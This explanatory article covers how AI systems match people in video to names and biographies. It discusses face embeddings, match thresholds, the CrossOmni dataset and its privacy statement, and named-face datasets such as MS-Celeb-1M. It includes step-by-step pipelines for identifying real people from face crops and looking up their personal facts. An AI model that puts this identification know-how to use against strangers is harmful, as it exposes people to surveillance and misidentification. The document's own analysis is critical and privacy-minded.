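# Identifying named people in video from how they look and what they do: AI datasets, privacy and safeguards

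## How a person in a video is matched to a name and a biography

Identifying a person in a video means linking their image to a name and sometimes to a biography, a text that gives facts such as their birthplace, career and relationships. In some research datasets, these facts are invented. Film researchers use identification to work out which actor appears in which shot. Police forces use it to look for suspects in surveillance footage, and developers of AI assistants want assistants to recognise people their users have introduced.

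Most systems find a person in the video, track them from frame to frame, convert what is visible into a form a computer can compare, look for the closest match among people already on file, and read facts from the matching record. A visual cue is anything in the video that helps identify the person. The face is usually the strongest cue, but build, clothing, way of moving, action and setting can also help.

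### Identification and its neighbours

Several other tasks use much the same software to answer different questions. In *FATE*, a talk from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Hanaoka (2025) phrases these questions as "same person or not?" for one-to-one verification, "who?" for a search, and "how old?" for age estimation.

One-to-one verification compares two images, as when a border gate compares a traveller with a passport photo. The software produces a similarity score, and a score above some threshold counts as a match. According to a NIST presentation on biometrics, that threshold is a policy set by the system's owner. Identification starts without a claimed identity and compares the new image with a gallery, the stored set of known people. A search through a million people therefore has a million chances of a false match, compared with one in verification.

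Re-identification means recognising that two recordings show the same person, with or without knowing the name. Much of the research concerns pedestrians who walk past several cameras in unchanged clothes. Brown, Kalogeiton and Zisserman (2021), in *Face, Body, Voice*, grouped every appearance of each character in films and television without using names. Such grouping can become harmful once a name turns up, because the name then applies to all the earlier footage as well. In the film *Juno*, the title character appears in the first shot, but viewers don't learn her name for 7.2 minutes. Gui, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *As the Story Unfolds*, built a system that stores an unnamed character's face and attaches the name once it comes up in the dialogue.

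Guessing an attribute such as age does not identify anyone by itself, since thousands of people share it. It can still shorten a list of candidates. (Legal definitions of these tasks differ from the engineering ones.)

### From frames to an embedding

In *LF-VideoQA*, Shaar, Thymes and colleagues (2026) needed names for the characters in 94 recent films, because a caption about "a woman in a green robe" can't be used to answer a question about what a named character believes. Their software detected faces six times a second and linked the detections within each shot into tracks, each following one face over time. It then named each track once instead of guessing separately for every frame.

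A track also gives the software several views to choose from. In *iQIYI-VID* (2018), Liu, Peng and colleagues used 600,000 clips of 5,000 celebrities. They ranked the faces in each clip by quality and combined the features of the best 32 into one set per clip. When a person turned away from the camera, Brown and colleagues tracked the body and used hair and clothes to connect it with a shot that showed the face. They searched only neighbouring shots because characters change costume between scenes.

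The next step requires a representation that changes little with lighting, angle or the person's age. This is usually an embedding, a list of numbers that a model computes from an image or text so that similar inputs get similar lists. Developers train face encoders, the models that compute embeddings of faces, to produce nearly the same list for two photographs of one person.

The alternative is a verbal description. This works when there are few candidates, because "the man in the black T-shirt" may well pick out one person in a room of four. It fails on a large scale because, as Li and Shi (2026) point out in *Parametric Multimodal User Memory*, "brown-haired man" fits thousands of people. They compared written descriptions with specialised encoders on faces, voices and other material, measuring recall, the share of known items a system correctly finds again. In the worst case, the descriptions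 achieved only 11% of the encoder's recall.

Their results also show why detection has to come before encoding. Given a whole photograph of two people, a face encoder picked out the intended person with a recall of only 0.05. Recall rose to 0.96 when a vision-language model (a model that takes images or video together with text) first located the right person. But the vision-language model's own image features were a poor substitute for the face encoder, scoring 0.54 on 20 people photographed at different ages, compared with the encoder's 0.81.

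### Cosine similarity, with an example

To compare two embeddings *a* and *b*, most systems compute the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}=\frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Real face embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but three are enough for an example.

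Suppose a gallery holds embeddings for Ana, Ben and Carla, its owner has set the match threshold at 0.6, and a new image gives the embedding (2, 1, 2). Every embedding in this example is a vector of length (magnitude) 3, so the cosine similarity of any two is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries, divided by 9.

| Person on file | Stored embedding | Sum of products with (2, 1, 2) | Cosine similarity |
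|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | (2, 2, 1) | 4 + 2 + 2 = 8 | 0.89 |
| Ben | (1, −2, 2) | 2 − 2 + 4 = 4 | 0.44 |
| Carla | (−2, 1, 2) | −4 + 1 + 4 = 1 | 0.11 |

Ana has the highest score and it is above the threshold, so the system returns her name. If Ana were removed from the gallery, Ben would have the highest score for the same image, at 0.44. That is below the threshold, so the system would return no match, whereas a system that always returns its best match would name Ben, who looks little like the person in the picture.

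In their working system, Shaar and colleagues also required the best match to be clearly closer than any other, and labelled anyone without such a match "Unknown". Gui and colleagues' system compared each face with the average embedding of each person on file. If none was close enough, it tried to match the voice under a stricter threshold, and if that failed too, it created a new entry.

### Rank-1 accuracy, and people who are not on file

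The standard measure of a search is rank-1 accuracy, the share of searches in which the top result is the right person. *PLGSA-Transformer* (2026) reports a test that searched for people in face masks among 858 unmasked faces. The right person was the top result in 669 of 858 searches, a rank-1 accuracy of 78.0%, and among the top five in 824, a rank-5 accuracy of 96.0%.

Algorithms are far more accurate on good photographs. NIST reported in 2019 that the best ones, searching portraits of 12 million people, ranked the right person first in all but about 0.1% of searches. In the same evaluation, however, for at least 5% of images the right person often ranked first with a score too low to distinguish true matches from false ones, so a human had to decide.

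Rank-1 accuracy counts only searches for people who are in the gallery. An investigator with a frame of surveillance video cannot know whether the person is on file, and if they are not, every name the system returns is wrong. Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*, tested how well a threshold, or minimum match score, guards against this. They set the threshold using good mugshots, then blurred or shrank the search images. At worst, it accepted fewer than 2% of the people who were in the gallery. Match scores fall with image quality, so a threshold that suits a portrait can reject nearly everyone in a poor video frame.

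Their own method drops the threshold and runs ten separately trained face matchers, accepting a name only if all ten rank the same person first. The agreed name was right 97–100% of the time, but the method missed many people. With images of 14 by 14 pixels, all ten agreed for only about 28% to 46% of those on file, depending on the gallery. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) instead uses the ranks of the top candidate's other photographs. If the candidate is the person in the picture, those photographs should rank high too.

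A false match is more persuasive when it comes from a larger gallery. In *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026) built six-photo lineups that included the closest wrong face from a gallery of 500, 5,000 or 24,000 mugshots. People picked the innocent lookalike more often, and more confidently, when it came from a larger gallery. The paper lists nine people whom police wrongly arrested after a witness made this mistake.

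### Three places to keep the link

Naming a person in a video requires a link between their appearance and their identity. That link can be in text supplied with the video, in a gallery outside the model, or in the model's parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Its location determines who can remove it and how.

A model can identify a person it has never come across before if it is given a text about them, but it can't do so without that text. In *Omni-Persona*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave omni-modal models, which take sound as well as images and text, a handful of entries. Each entry could combine a photograph, a voice sample and a text about one person. The model then received a new picture and a question, and had to find the matching entry and answer from its text. The CrossOmni dataset, presented in *Cross-Modal Coreference Alignment* (Liu, Wang and colleagues,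 2026), sets the same kind of task with television clips and written biographies.

A gallery is kept from one question to the next, but its owner can add or delete a person without changing the model. It can also be small. *Measuring the evolution of camera distance across a century of film* (2026) matches the faces in each film only against photographs of that film's cast. The method had earlier reached an F1 score of 0.852 out of 1 for naming people. F1 combines recall with precision, which is the share of assigned names that are right.

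The two arrangements are easy to combine. Shaar and colleagues used a gallery to find each name, then drew it beside the face so that the vision-language model received it as text in the frame. Li and Shi attached their store of embeddings to the model itself, where a match makes the model more likely to produce a marker for that person as the next word. The model's trained parameters stay frozen and each new person is added as a row in a table, so although Li and Shi call the store parametric, a person can be deleted from it as from a gallery.

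Links between faces and names in a model's parameters are harder to see than those in a database, and they can't be removed by deleting a row. Models can learn them in training, for instance from captioned pictures, as CLIP did. *Mandela-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models use the picture in front of them or rely on remembered versions of it, includes a check that gives a direct indication of such links. It pairs each of 40 recognisable faces with a name and asks whether the name is right. Kimi-K3 answered yes to 87.5% of the correct names and 10.0% of wrong names of the same gender; for Qwen3.6-27B the figures were 82.5% and 0.0%. A general tendency to answer yes would have produced far more errors on the wrong names.

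*Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models* (2024) describes how a model answers a factual question about a picture from its parameters. The model first recognises the subject of the picture, then recalls facts about it. In *Find the Clue, Not the Scene*, Min, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured which step fails in four recent models, using pictures whose subjects included landmarks and paintings as well as people. Misrecognition accounted for 76.3% of the errors. When the researchers supplied the name in place of the picture, the models answered 84.9% of those failed questions correctly, so they already had most of the facts.

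It can be hard to tell which link a model has used. A model that correctly names a film character may have used the dialogue or information about the film memorized in training. Gui and colleagues tested this with clips from four films released after the models' training ended. Gemini-3.1-Pro named 80.5% of characters correctly in these clips, compared with 82.5% in the older films. The accuracy of random guessing fell by more than two percentage points because the new clips were harder, so memorization probably contributed little to the results of this test.

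### What a biography adds

Matching a person in a video to a biography, rather than only a name, gives the searcher the person's birthplace, employer and relatives without further searching.

Biographical facts also help to find the match. Suppose a face search returns five people with nearly equal scores, and the video shows the person in a paramedic's uniform. If only one of the five biographies mentions an ambulance service, that can settle who it is. *What, When, and How* (2026), a paper on spoken descriptions of films for blind viewers, reports a gain from text that gives much less than a biography, only which characters are in the scene. Its face-matching software, tested on 230 labelled faces, had a precision of 46.7% and a recall of 71.7%. Restricting the candidates to characters mentioned in the accompanying description removed most of the wrong names, raising precision to 83.9%,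 while recall fell to 65.7%.

A wrong match also attaches someone else's entire biography to the person in the video. In the face-matching part of *Omni-Persona*, Gemini-3.6-Flash at its medium setting answered 71.3% of questions correctly when the pictured person was among the entries supplied. When the person was missing, it correctly declined to answer only 6.0% of the time.

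## CrossOmni, a dataset of television clips with written biographies

CrossOmni is a dataset for testing and training omni-modal models on television clips with written biographies. A model receives a clip, its sound and biographies of people in it, then answers a multiple-choice question that often requires matching someone on screen to the right biography. Liu and colleagues assembled 4,147 clips and 39,726 questions, and presented the dataset in July 2026 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. The people on screen are real actors, identified by their characters' names. A language model wrote the biographies and invented most of their content.

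Liu and colleagues wanted to know why models that can handle video, sound or text separately do worse when a question starts in one and ends in another. They attribute this to difficulty with cross-modal coreference, which means working out that a figure in the picture, a voice on the soundtrack and a name in a text all refer to one person. Their aim was not to identify people, but the same task would be identification if the text contained true facts about a real person.

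### Six television series

The clips come from *TVQA*, an older dataset for testing how well software answers questions about video. To build it, Lei, Yu and colleagues (2018) cut 925 episodes of six American series into 21,793 clips of 60 to 90 seconds. Three are sitcoms (*The Big Bang Theory*, *How I Met Your Mother* and *Friends*), two are medical dramas (*Grey's Anatomy* and *House*), and one is a crime series (*Castle*).

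TVQA already connected names with people. Lei and colleagues aligned the subtitles with transcripts to add the speakers' names, so the sample on UNC Chapel Hill's *TVQA Dataset* download page has "(Ted:)" and "(Barney:)" before their lines. For *The Big Bang Theory*, UNC Chapel Hill's *TVQA+ Dataset* also marks where characters appear in individual frames, using boxes with labels such as "Howard".

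Liu and colleagues kept only clips with human-written subtitles and continuous timestamps. They set aside 2,460 questions on 1,422 clips for testing and left 37,266 questions on 2,725 clips for training. There are nine types of question, because both the clue to a person and the answer can be in the sound, the video or a biography. For example, a model may have to work out who spoke a particular line in the sound, then find that person's occupation in a biography.

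### Writing the biographies

AI models produced nearly all of the material apart from the subtitles. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open vision-language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, described selected frames, and Qwen3-8B, Alibaba's text-only model, combined these descriptions into one for each clip. A third model, Qwen3-Omni, labelled the voices by answering yes-or-no questions, such as whether the speech sounded angry.

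The pipeline also produced a description of each speaker's appearance and clothing. The prompt has a slot for information from the subtitles, such as the speaker's name, and states that one person in the video is speaking. When two people are in view, the model has to identify the speaker, and a mistake attaches one character's name to a description of the other. Liu and colleagues added two checks for this error. If descriptions of the same name differed completely, the pipeline kept the most frequent one, and if two names had roughly the same description, it rejected them.

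Qwen3-8B then wrote a biography from a name and a description of clothing. Its instructions were to write a detailed life story covering birthplace, education, career, relationships and personality. It gave Beckett, the detective in *Castle*, a family of artists and educators in Wilmington, North Carolina. It gave another detective, Raglan, a birth year of 1972 and a family of modest means in Mumbai.

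Some of the facts are real, though. The biography of House describes him as Dr. Gregory House, a brilliant but socially awkward physician, which matches the series and would be hard to guess from his clothes. One question is about a character who joined Princeton-Plainsboro Teaching Hospital, where *House* takes place. Qwen3-8B had evidently learned some facts about the series and used them.

Liu and colleagues then merged the descriptions of appearance into the biographies to connect each biography to the video. They used Qwen3-8B to write questions from all this material, to check that each question fitted only one person and that the annotations supported the answer, and to add three wrong options to each question.

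Five college students checked samples of 1,000 items. They agreed with 93.1% of the automatic voice labels, and they judged 96.8% of the video descriptions correct and 98.3% of the questions answerable. They checked the biographies only for inappropriate or illegal content.

### From brown pants to a birthdate

One of the published examples asks when "the person wearing brown pants and a black t-shirt" was born. The options are three dates in 1985 and one in 1984. The training questions come with written-out reasoning in four steps, which for this question would go as follows:

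1. Work out where the clue and the answer are. Clothing is visible in the video, and the birthdate has to come from a biography.
2. Find the person in brown pants and a black T-shirt in the video.
3. Find that person's biography.
4. Read the birthdate in it and choose the matching option.

The model can identify the person in step 3 in several ways. Another character may address the person by name. The model may recognise the actor's face from its training, since all six series are popular, and recall the character's name. Or it can look for a biography that mentions brown pants and a black T-shirt. Liu and colleagues' prompt for this type of question recommends describing the person's appearance and using that description to find the right text.

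An invented biography can also mislead a model at this step. In a clip from *House*, the doctor Chase sits beside a woman in a hospital bed and asks whether she hurts anywhere else. His biography says he was in a serious car accident in 2015, and the model has to describe the accident victim's voice. Qwen3-Omni-Thinking identified Chase from the text but then mistook the patient for him, so it chose a calm, quiet female voice instead of a calm, deep male one. The mistake is understandable because the patient is the one who looks injured. Some other errors in CrossOmni may also come from biographies that clash with the scene.

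### Scores before and after training

Liu and colleagues tested 13 models. Each question has four options, so guessing would be right about 25% of the time. The table shows the average accuracy for each combination of clue and answer.

| Clue in | Answer in sound | Answer in video | Answer in biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 46.9% | 41.8% | 46.0% |
| Video | 32.6% | 55.8% | 48.6% |
| Biography | 35.9% | 47.8% | 64.4% |

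The birthdate question belongs to the video-to-biography type, where the average score was 48.6%. Qwen3-Omni-Thinking did best with 69.4%, and Baichuan-Omni scored 22.8%, slightly worse than guessing. All 13 models tested were open ones from 2024 and 2025, so the strongest models of late 2026 would probably do considerably better.

Some types of question may be harder than others, so Liu and colleagues took 150 questions from each type that stays within one source and moved only the answer or only the clue. Accuracy still fell when the two were in different sources. *Vision-Language Models Struggle to Align Entities across Modalities* (2025) reports a similar weakness with objects. Models did much worse than humans at using an object's attribute in a picture to look up another of its attributes in a text, or the reverse, particularly when the scene held many objects.

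Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised the average video-to-biography score only from 48.6% to 50.2%, but a longer prompt raised it to 56.0%. Liu and colleagues call the longer prompt in-context learning, which usually means including worked examples, but the version they print instead lists steps similar to the four above. With the longer prompt, Baichuan-Omni's score more than doubled, to 49.8%, while the score of Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, a small model, fell from 44.0% to 40.5%.

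Training had a larger effect on that small model. Liu and colleagues first fine-tuned it on the written-out reasoning, which raised its accuracy from 44.0% to 51.4%. They then used a form of reinforcement learning called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes several answers to each question and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. After 982 questions with four answers each, accuracy reached 65.3%.

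Part of the score came from a larger language model that graded the reasoning. It gave one point for finding the person in the video, one for using the person's appearance to find the right text, and one for taking the answer from that text. Without the rewards for reasoning, the model's accuracy across all nine types was 52.7% instead of 58.6%.

It is less clear what the model got better at. The next table compares it with the larger Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, before any training and after both stages.

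| Type of question | 3B before | 3B after | 7B before | 7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biography only | 57.2% | 87.4% | 83.3% | 88.8% |
| Video only | 63.2% | 69.0% | 64.4% | 67.4% |
| Video to biography | 44.0% | 65.3% | 59.9% | 64.9% |

The small model improved by 30 percentage points at answering questions from the biographies alone and by 6 at answering them from the video. The larger model, which could already read the biographies well, gained 5 points on video-to-biography questions. The test appears to have 259 questions of this type, since most of the reported scores are exact fractions of 259, so 5 points would be about 13 questions. A good part of the small model's gain therefore probably came from reading the biographies better, and less of it from recognizing people better.

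The training also improved the small model's scores on three other benchmarks, from 40.5% to 54.6% on Daily-Omni, from 48.1% to 57.8% on AVUT and from 43.5% to 44.5% on WorldSense. Its WorldSense score had fallen to 39.2% after fine-tuning alone. All three benchmarks consist of questions about video and sound, with no biographies, so the gains suggest that the training improved reasoning about video in general but don't show whether the model can match new people to new biographies.

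### A shortcut through the text

Because Liu and colleagues merged the descriptions of appearance into the biographies, a model may be able to answer a video-to-biography question without the video. Suppose the question and the biography with the right birthdate both mention brown pants and a black T-shirt. The model can then find the date by searching the biographies for those words, because the text alone links appearance to identity.

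One published answer suggests that trained models use these descriptions. When asked which medical school a speaker attended, the trained small model identified him as House "as indicated by the text" and added that House "is described as" wearing a white wig and a black coat. This is weak evidence, because the model could have detected the wig in the clip and wrongly attributed it to the text.

The average score is 48.6% on video-to-biography questions and 64.4% on questions about the biographies alone. This gap is some evidence that the video questions take more than matching words, since otherwise they should be nearly as easy as the others. But the gap could just as easily come from the word-matching shortcut itself as from trouble with the video. A model that takes the shortcut has to look up two things in the text, first the clothes and then the date, and the biography may describe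 the clothes in different words.

Liu and colleagues don't report a test with the video removed, which would settle the matter. Oh and colleagues ran this test on *Omni-Persona*, which also supplies short biographies, by removing the pictures and sound and leaving the text unchanged. On questions that start from a face, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B fell from 28% correct to 3%, and another small model, Gemma4-E2B, fell from 44% to 3%. The text alone was almost useless because all four biographies in a question contain the kind of fact the model has to find, each with a different value, and Oh and colleagues had a language model rewrite them in one style so that the wording didn't give away the right one.

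Invented facts do guard against a different shortcut, which is answering from knowledge of the show. When Lei and colleagues gave people TVQA's original questions without video or subtitles, they got 32.6% right, compared with 20% for guessing among five options. Lei and colleagues attribute the difference to people's knowledge of the shows, which wouldn't help with a birthdate that a language model made up. But a model that remembers a face from its training can still recall the character's name and look it up in the text. Gui and colleagues tested for this kind of recall with films released after their models were trained, which isn't possible with clips that were already in a public dataset in 2018.

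### People who have no biography

CrossOmni's scores don't show how well a model could name a stranger. The checks on the questions removed any without an answer in the biographies, and none of the four options is "none of these people". The model therefore chooses among a handful of people, one of whom is always right. Clothing is a usable clue only because the biography describes what the person is wearing in that clip, so it wouldn't help someone recognize the same person in different clothes a week later.

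Training on questions that always have an answer could make a model worse at handling strangers. In about half of the 750 questions in *Omni-Persona*, the right person is missing and the model should decline to answer. More reasoning did not help Gemini-3.6-Flash, which declined in 9.2% of these cases at its medium setting and 4.5% at its high one.

Oh and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, the small model from the CrossOmni experiments, with different shares of unanswerable questions. When trained without any, it got 43.0% of the answerable questions right and declined 0.6% of the unanswerable ones. When trained on equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, it declined 63.0% of the unanswerable ones, but its accuracy on the answerable ones fell to 24.3%. Every question in CrossOmni has an answer, so a model trained on it would probably attach some biography to almost anyone.

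### Is the privacy risk minimal?

In their ethics statement, Liu and colleagues judge that CrossOmni adds minimal privacy risk beyond that of TVQA. They say that TVQA is publicly available for academic use, that they follow its licence and release only their annotations, not the video, and that their processing adds no personally identifiable information.

A correct answer gives the character's name and a birthdate that is not the actor's. A model needs the biography in its input to answer, so removing the text removes the link between the person on screen and the name. Because the same characters recur in many clips, a model could in principle have stored some of these links in its parameters during training. Liu and colleagues didn't test for this, but such a model would mostly have memorised details about fictional characters.

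Links in the parameters are much harder to remove. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Benchmarking Vision Language Model Unlearning via Fictitious Facial Identity Dataset*, pairing 400 computer-generated faces with randomly chosen names, addresses, health records and criminal histories. They trained models to link each face to its facts, then tried four methods of making the models forget 5% of the people. None worked well without damaging what the models were supposed to keep. One method got the model to refuse questions about those people, but a test for traces of the training data showed that it hadn't forgotten the facts.

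Ma and colleagues' dataset also goes further than CrossOmni because its faces are artificial as well as its facts. Artificial faces are common in research on forgetting. *Towards Benign Memory Forgetting for Selective Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025) presents 1,000 fictitious profiles with generated faces as a way to ensure "complete privacy safety", and *Unlearning Under Imbalance* (2026) uses 4,000 generated faces.

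"Complete" is too strong a word, because *Unveiling Synthetic Faces* (Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, 2024) examined six synthetic datasets for training face recognition and found that each contained faces leaked from the real photographs used to train the generator. Generated portraits wouldn't have been enough for CrossOmni anyway, since it needs people who move and talk to each other.

A character's name offers an actor little protection, because anyone can look up who played Beckett. Some guests appear under their own names. The most distinctive nouns in TVQA's questions about Sheldon and Leonard, two characters in *The Big Bang Theory*, include "Wil" and "Stephen", probably Wil Wheaton and Stephen Hawking, who both played themselves in the series. CrossOmni uses about a fifth of TVQA's clips, and Liu and colleagues don't mention leaving such guests out. If CrossOmni includes any of these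 guests, the pipeline may have written a false life story for a real person and attached it to that person's face.

A related problem is that Qwen3-8B could add true facts to a biography if given a real person's name. It was told to write House's life story from a name and some clothes, and it added details about the character from its training data. The students who checked the biographies would not have caught a true fact such as an actor's birthplace, because their task was to spot inappropriate or illegal content.

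Researchers who want TVQA's video frames must sign an agreement and may not pass the frames on, according to UNC Chapel Hill, while the subtitles with the speakers' names are free to download. These terms control who gets copies of the frames, but they don't establish that the actors, who agreed to appear in a television series, also agreed to this use of their faces.

The larger gap in the ethics statement is that it covers the information in the dataset but not what a model learns to do with it. The model is trained to find a person in a video, describe them, look for the matching text and read facts from it. This procedure doesn't depend on the facts being false, so it would work equally well on a company's staff profiles or the true biographies in other datasets.

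Researchers are already working on versions of this task for real people. *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses invented people to simulate an assistant that learns to recognise its user's acquaintances from photos on a phone or descriptions in messages. *Multimodal Coreference Resolution for Chinese Social Media Dialogues* (2025) links people mentioned in comments on Douyin, a Chinese short-video platform, to heads in the videos, with a focus on celebrities.

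CrossOmni probably doesn't add much to this ability. After all its training, the small model scored 65.3% on video-to-biography questions, below the 69.4% that Qwen3-Omni-Thinking scored with no CrossOmni training. Someone who wanted to name strangers would do far better with a face encoder and a gallery. So "minimal" may well be right for this dataset, but the invented biographies are only part of the reason, and they would protect no one once a user replaced them with true ones.

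## Datasets of real people labelled by name

CrossOmni's biographies are mostly invented, but many older datasets link real people's faces to their own names. Labelling faces by hand is slow because someone has to recognise each one, so researchers looked for names that already came with the pictures, first in captions and scripts and later in web searches.

### Names from captions, scripts and searches

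News photo captions often name the people pictured without making clear whose face is whose. In *Who's In the Picture* (2005), Tamara Berg and colleagues worked on matching the names to the faces. Television subtitles show when each line is spoken but usually not who says it. Scripts name the speaker, so software can match the dialogue in the two to work out who is speaking at each moment. If only one face on screen is moving its lips, the name probably belongs to that face.

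Josef Sivic, Mark Everingham and Andrew Zisserman used this method on *Buffy the Vampire Slayer* in 2009, and *TVQA* later aligned subtitles with transcripts in the same way. The early datasets were small, with about 19 characters in the one for *Buffy* and about eight in one for *The Big Bang Theory*, according to a comparison by Liu and colleagues at the Chinese streaming service iQIYI (not the team that made CrossOmni). In 2017 Arsha Nagrani and Zisserman named characters in *Sherlock* without a script, starting from web photographs of the cast.

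Most web video has no script, but a celebrity's name works as a search term. *VoxCeleb* (Nagrani, Chung and Zisserman, 2017) used name searches to collect speech from more than 1,000 celebrities. The software searched YouTube for each name plus the word "interview", looked for a face whose lip movements matched the sound, and used face recognition to confirm that the face was the celebrity's. For the larger *VoxCeleb2* (2018), the software downloaded the top 100 videos for each name and took the person's nationality from Wikipedia. Together, the two datasets contain more than a million stretches of speech from over 7,000 speakers.

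*EACELEB* (2022) describes a similar system for speakers of East Asian languages. The system takes a person's name and returns the parts of YouTube videos in which that person talks.

### iQIYI-VID

iQIYI already had the videos and a database of celebrities, so its researchers could work on a much larger scale, with the 600,000 clips of 5,000 celebrities in iQIYI-VID. A separate release from 2019 has twice as many people but fewer clips, with 10,034 celebrities in just over 200,000, according to *Frame Aggregation and Multi-Modal Fusion Framework for Video-Based Person Recognition* (2020).

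Liu and colleagues started from iQIYI's 500,000 most popular videos, which included films, series, variety shows and news. They cut the videos into shots, kept those between one and 30 seconds long, and used a head detector to remove shots that did not have exactly one main person. Software then provisionally identified the main person in each clip by comparing the faces in it with the celebrity database.

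To name clips with no recognisable face, the software grouped clips from the same video by clothing and gave each group the most common name among its recognised faces. It could therefore name an actor seen only from behind if they wore the same coat in a shot that showed their face. Human labellers compared each clip with three reference clips of the celebrity, and other labellers repeated the check. In a random tenth of the dataset, no more than 0.2% of the labels were wrong.

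To test recognition, Liu and colleagues had a model rank clips for each celebrity, with about 85,000 clips of other people mixed in. They measured mean average precision, which is high when a person's own clips rank above other people's.

| Cue | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| Face | 85.2% |
| Head, including hair and accessories | 54.3% |
| Voice | 11.8% |
| Body, including clothes | 5.1% |
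| All four | 87.8% |

The voice was a poor cue because the person on screen often wasn't the one speaking, and voice actors dubbed some performers. Clothes had worked well for labelling clips within one video, but they were almost useless across videos. Actors change costume between shows, and in some shows several characters wear the same uniform. Adding the other cues still raised the score by 2.6 points over using the face alone. A better way of combining the cues and an ensemble of models brought the score to 89.7%.

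### KVQA, from a face to a fact

iQIYI-VID's labels stop at the person's identity. Shah, Mishra and colleagues (2019), in *KVQA*, went on to facts about the person, with 183,007 questions about 18,880 people in 24,602 pictures from Wikipedia. Annotators identified the people in each picture from left to right, using the Wikipedia captions as an aid, and suggested types of question. Shah and colleagues then got the answers from Wikidata, a public database of facts that volunteers edit.

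The answers are therefore facts about real people. One question is about the age gap between Cheryl and Simon Cowell in a picture from *The X Factor* (24 years). Another is which person in a picture was ever married to Paula Ben-Gurion.

KVQA also includes a gallery of reference pictures of 69,000 people from Wikidata. Shah and colleagues started with a list of 114,000 people, drawn from KVQA and MS-Celeb-1M, but couldn't find pictures of the rest. At least 50,000 people in the gallery don't appear in any question, and they make the search harder, as strangers would in a real search.

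One picture shows the leaders of Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa at the G20 summit in Brisbane in 2014. The question is who founded the political party of the person second from the left. A system can answer it in four steps:

1. Detect the faces and use their positions to pick the second from the left.
2. Compute an embedding of that face and compare it with the gallery. The closest match should be Narendra Modi.
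3. Look up Modi in Wikidata and find his party, the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP).
4. Look up the BJP and read the name of its founder, which KVQA gives as Syama Prasad Mookerjee.

The last fact is doubtful, because Mookerjee died in 1953 and the BJP was founded in 1980. He founded an earlier party from which the BJP descended. Even a system that carries out all four steps perfectly will repeat any mistake in the database.

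In 2019 the second step often failed. FaceNet, a widely used face encoder, found 82.2% of the people when it searched among KVQA's 18,000 and 71.4% among all 69,000. The best question-answering model tested got 59.2% of the questions right when it was given the identities. This fell to 49.5% when FaceNet had to find the person among 18,000 and to 36.0% with 69,000, although in the last test the model also had many more kinds of facts to sort through.

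### WIKIPerson, with or without a photograph on file

KVQA's gallery consists of photographs. Sun, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Named Entity Linking*, tested whether text could replace them. Their dataset, WIKIPerson, has 48,000 news pictures of 13,000 people, and a system has to find each person among about 120,000 with Wikipedia entries. They used a face encoder to match the news pictures to photographs, and CLIP, a model trained on about 400 million captioned pictures, to match them to text. The table shows how often the right person ranked first.

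| What is on file for each person | Before training on WIKIPerson | After training |
|---|---|---|
| One photograph | 31.0% | 42.1% |
| Name | 43.9% | 55.3% |
| Name and short description | 45.9% | 59.5% |
| Photograph, name and description | 59.0% | 73.7% |

In the second row, CLIP chose the right name out of 120,000 in 43.9% of cases without any photograph on file, so its parameters must already have encoded many of the links between faces and names.

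The two methods also made different mistakes. CLIP correctly identified a picture of Bill Clinton, but the face encoder chose Andy Gill, who looks very like him. When the picture showed Tiger Woods, the face encoder was right and CLIP ranked him second on a list of three professional golfers. CLIP had apparently detected that the picture showed a golfer, which narrows the possible names but isn't enough to identify him.

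### The million names in MS-Celeb-1M

MS-Celeb-1M, from which KVQA took part of its list of people, was by far the largest public dataset of named faces when Microsoft researchers released it in 2016. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2016) wanted software to recognise a million celebrities and link each face to the person's record in Freebase, a public database of facts. The record distinguishes Anne Hathaway, the American actress born in 1982, from Anne Hathaway, Shakespeare's wife, and includes details such as the person's profession and films.

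Guo and colleagues ranked real people in Freebase by how often their names appeared on the web and chose the top million. They then used search engines to collect about 100 pictures of each of the top 100,000, some 10 million in all. These were too many to check by hand, and some were wrong. One picture filed under Steve Jobs blends his face with that of Ashton Kutcher, who played him in a film.

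Guo and colleagues trained a model with a separate output for each of the 100,000 people instead of using a gallery. It gave a name for 72.8% of a random set of pictures, and 95% of those names were right. It couldn't have done much better, since about a quarter of the people in the test were not among those 100,000.

In a model of this kind, the parameters store the link between a face and a name. Deleting a person's output would stop the model from naming them, but the rest of the model would keep whatever it had learned from their pictures. Developers often remove all the outputs and use what remains as a face encoder. This encoder doesn't contain a list of names, but its accuracy comes from training on pictures of people who were labelled by name.

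Most of the people in the dataset are American and British actors, according to *Microsoft Celeb* (Harvey, 2021), an investigation by the artist and researcher Adam Harvey. He searched people's Wikipedia descriptions for the word "journalist" and found 798 journalists with 69,219 pictures, though the search would also pick up television presenters, who expect people to know their faces. Microsoft distributed 220 pictures of the artist Ai Weiwei, 107 of the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, 104 of the filmmaker Laura Poitras and 101 of the women's rights activist Manal al-Sharif.

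Microsoft distributed only the names of the other 900,000 people on the list, but it encouraged others to find pictures of them. The 900,000 included Shoshana Zuboff, who wrote *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, and Julie Brill, a former member of the US Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers' privacy. One research group with ties to SenseTime, a Chinese surveillance company, searched for the names on the list and collected about 7 million pictures of another 285,000 people.

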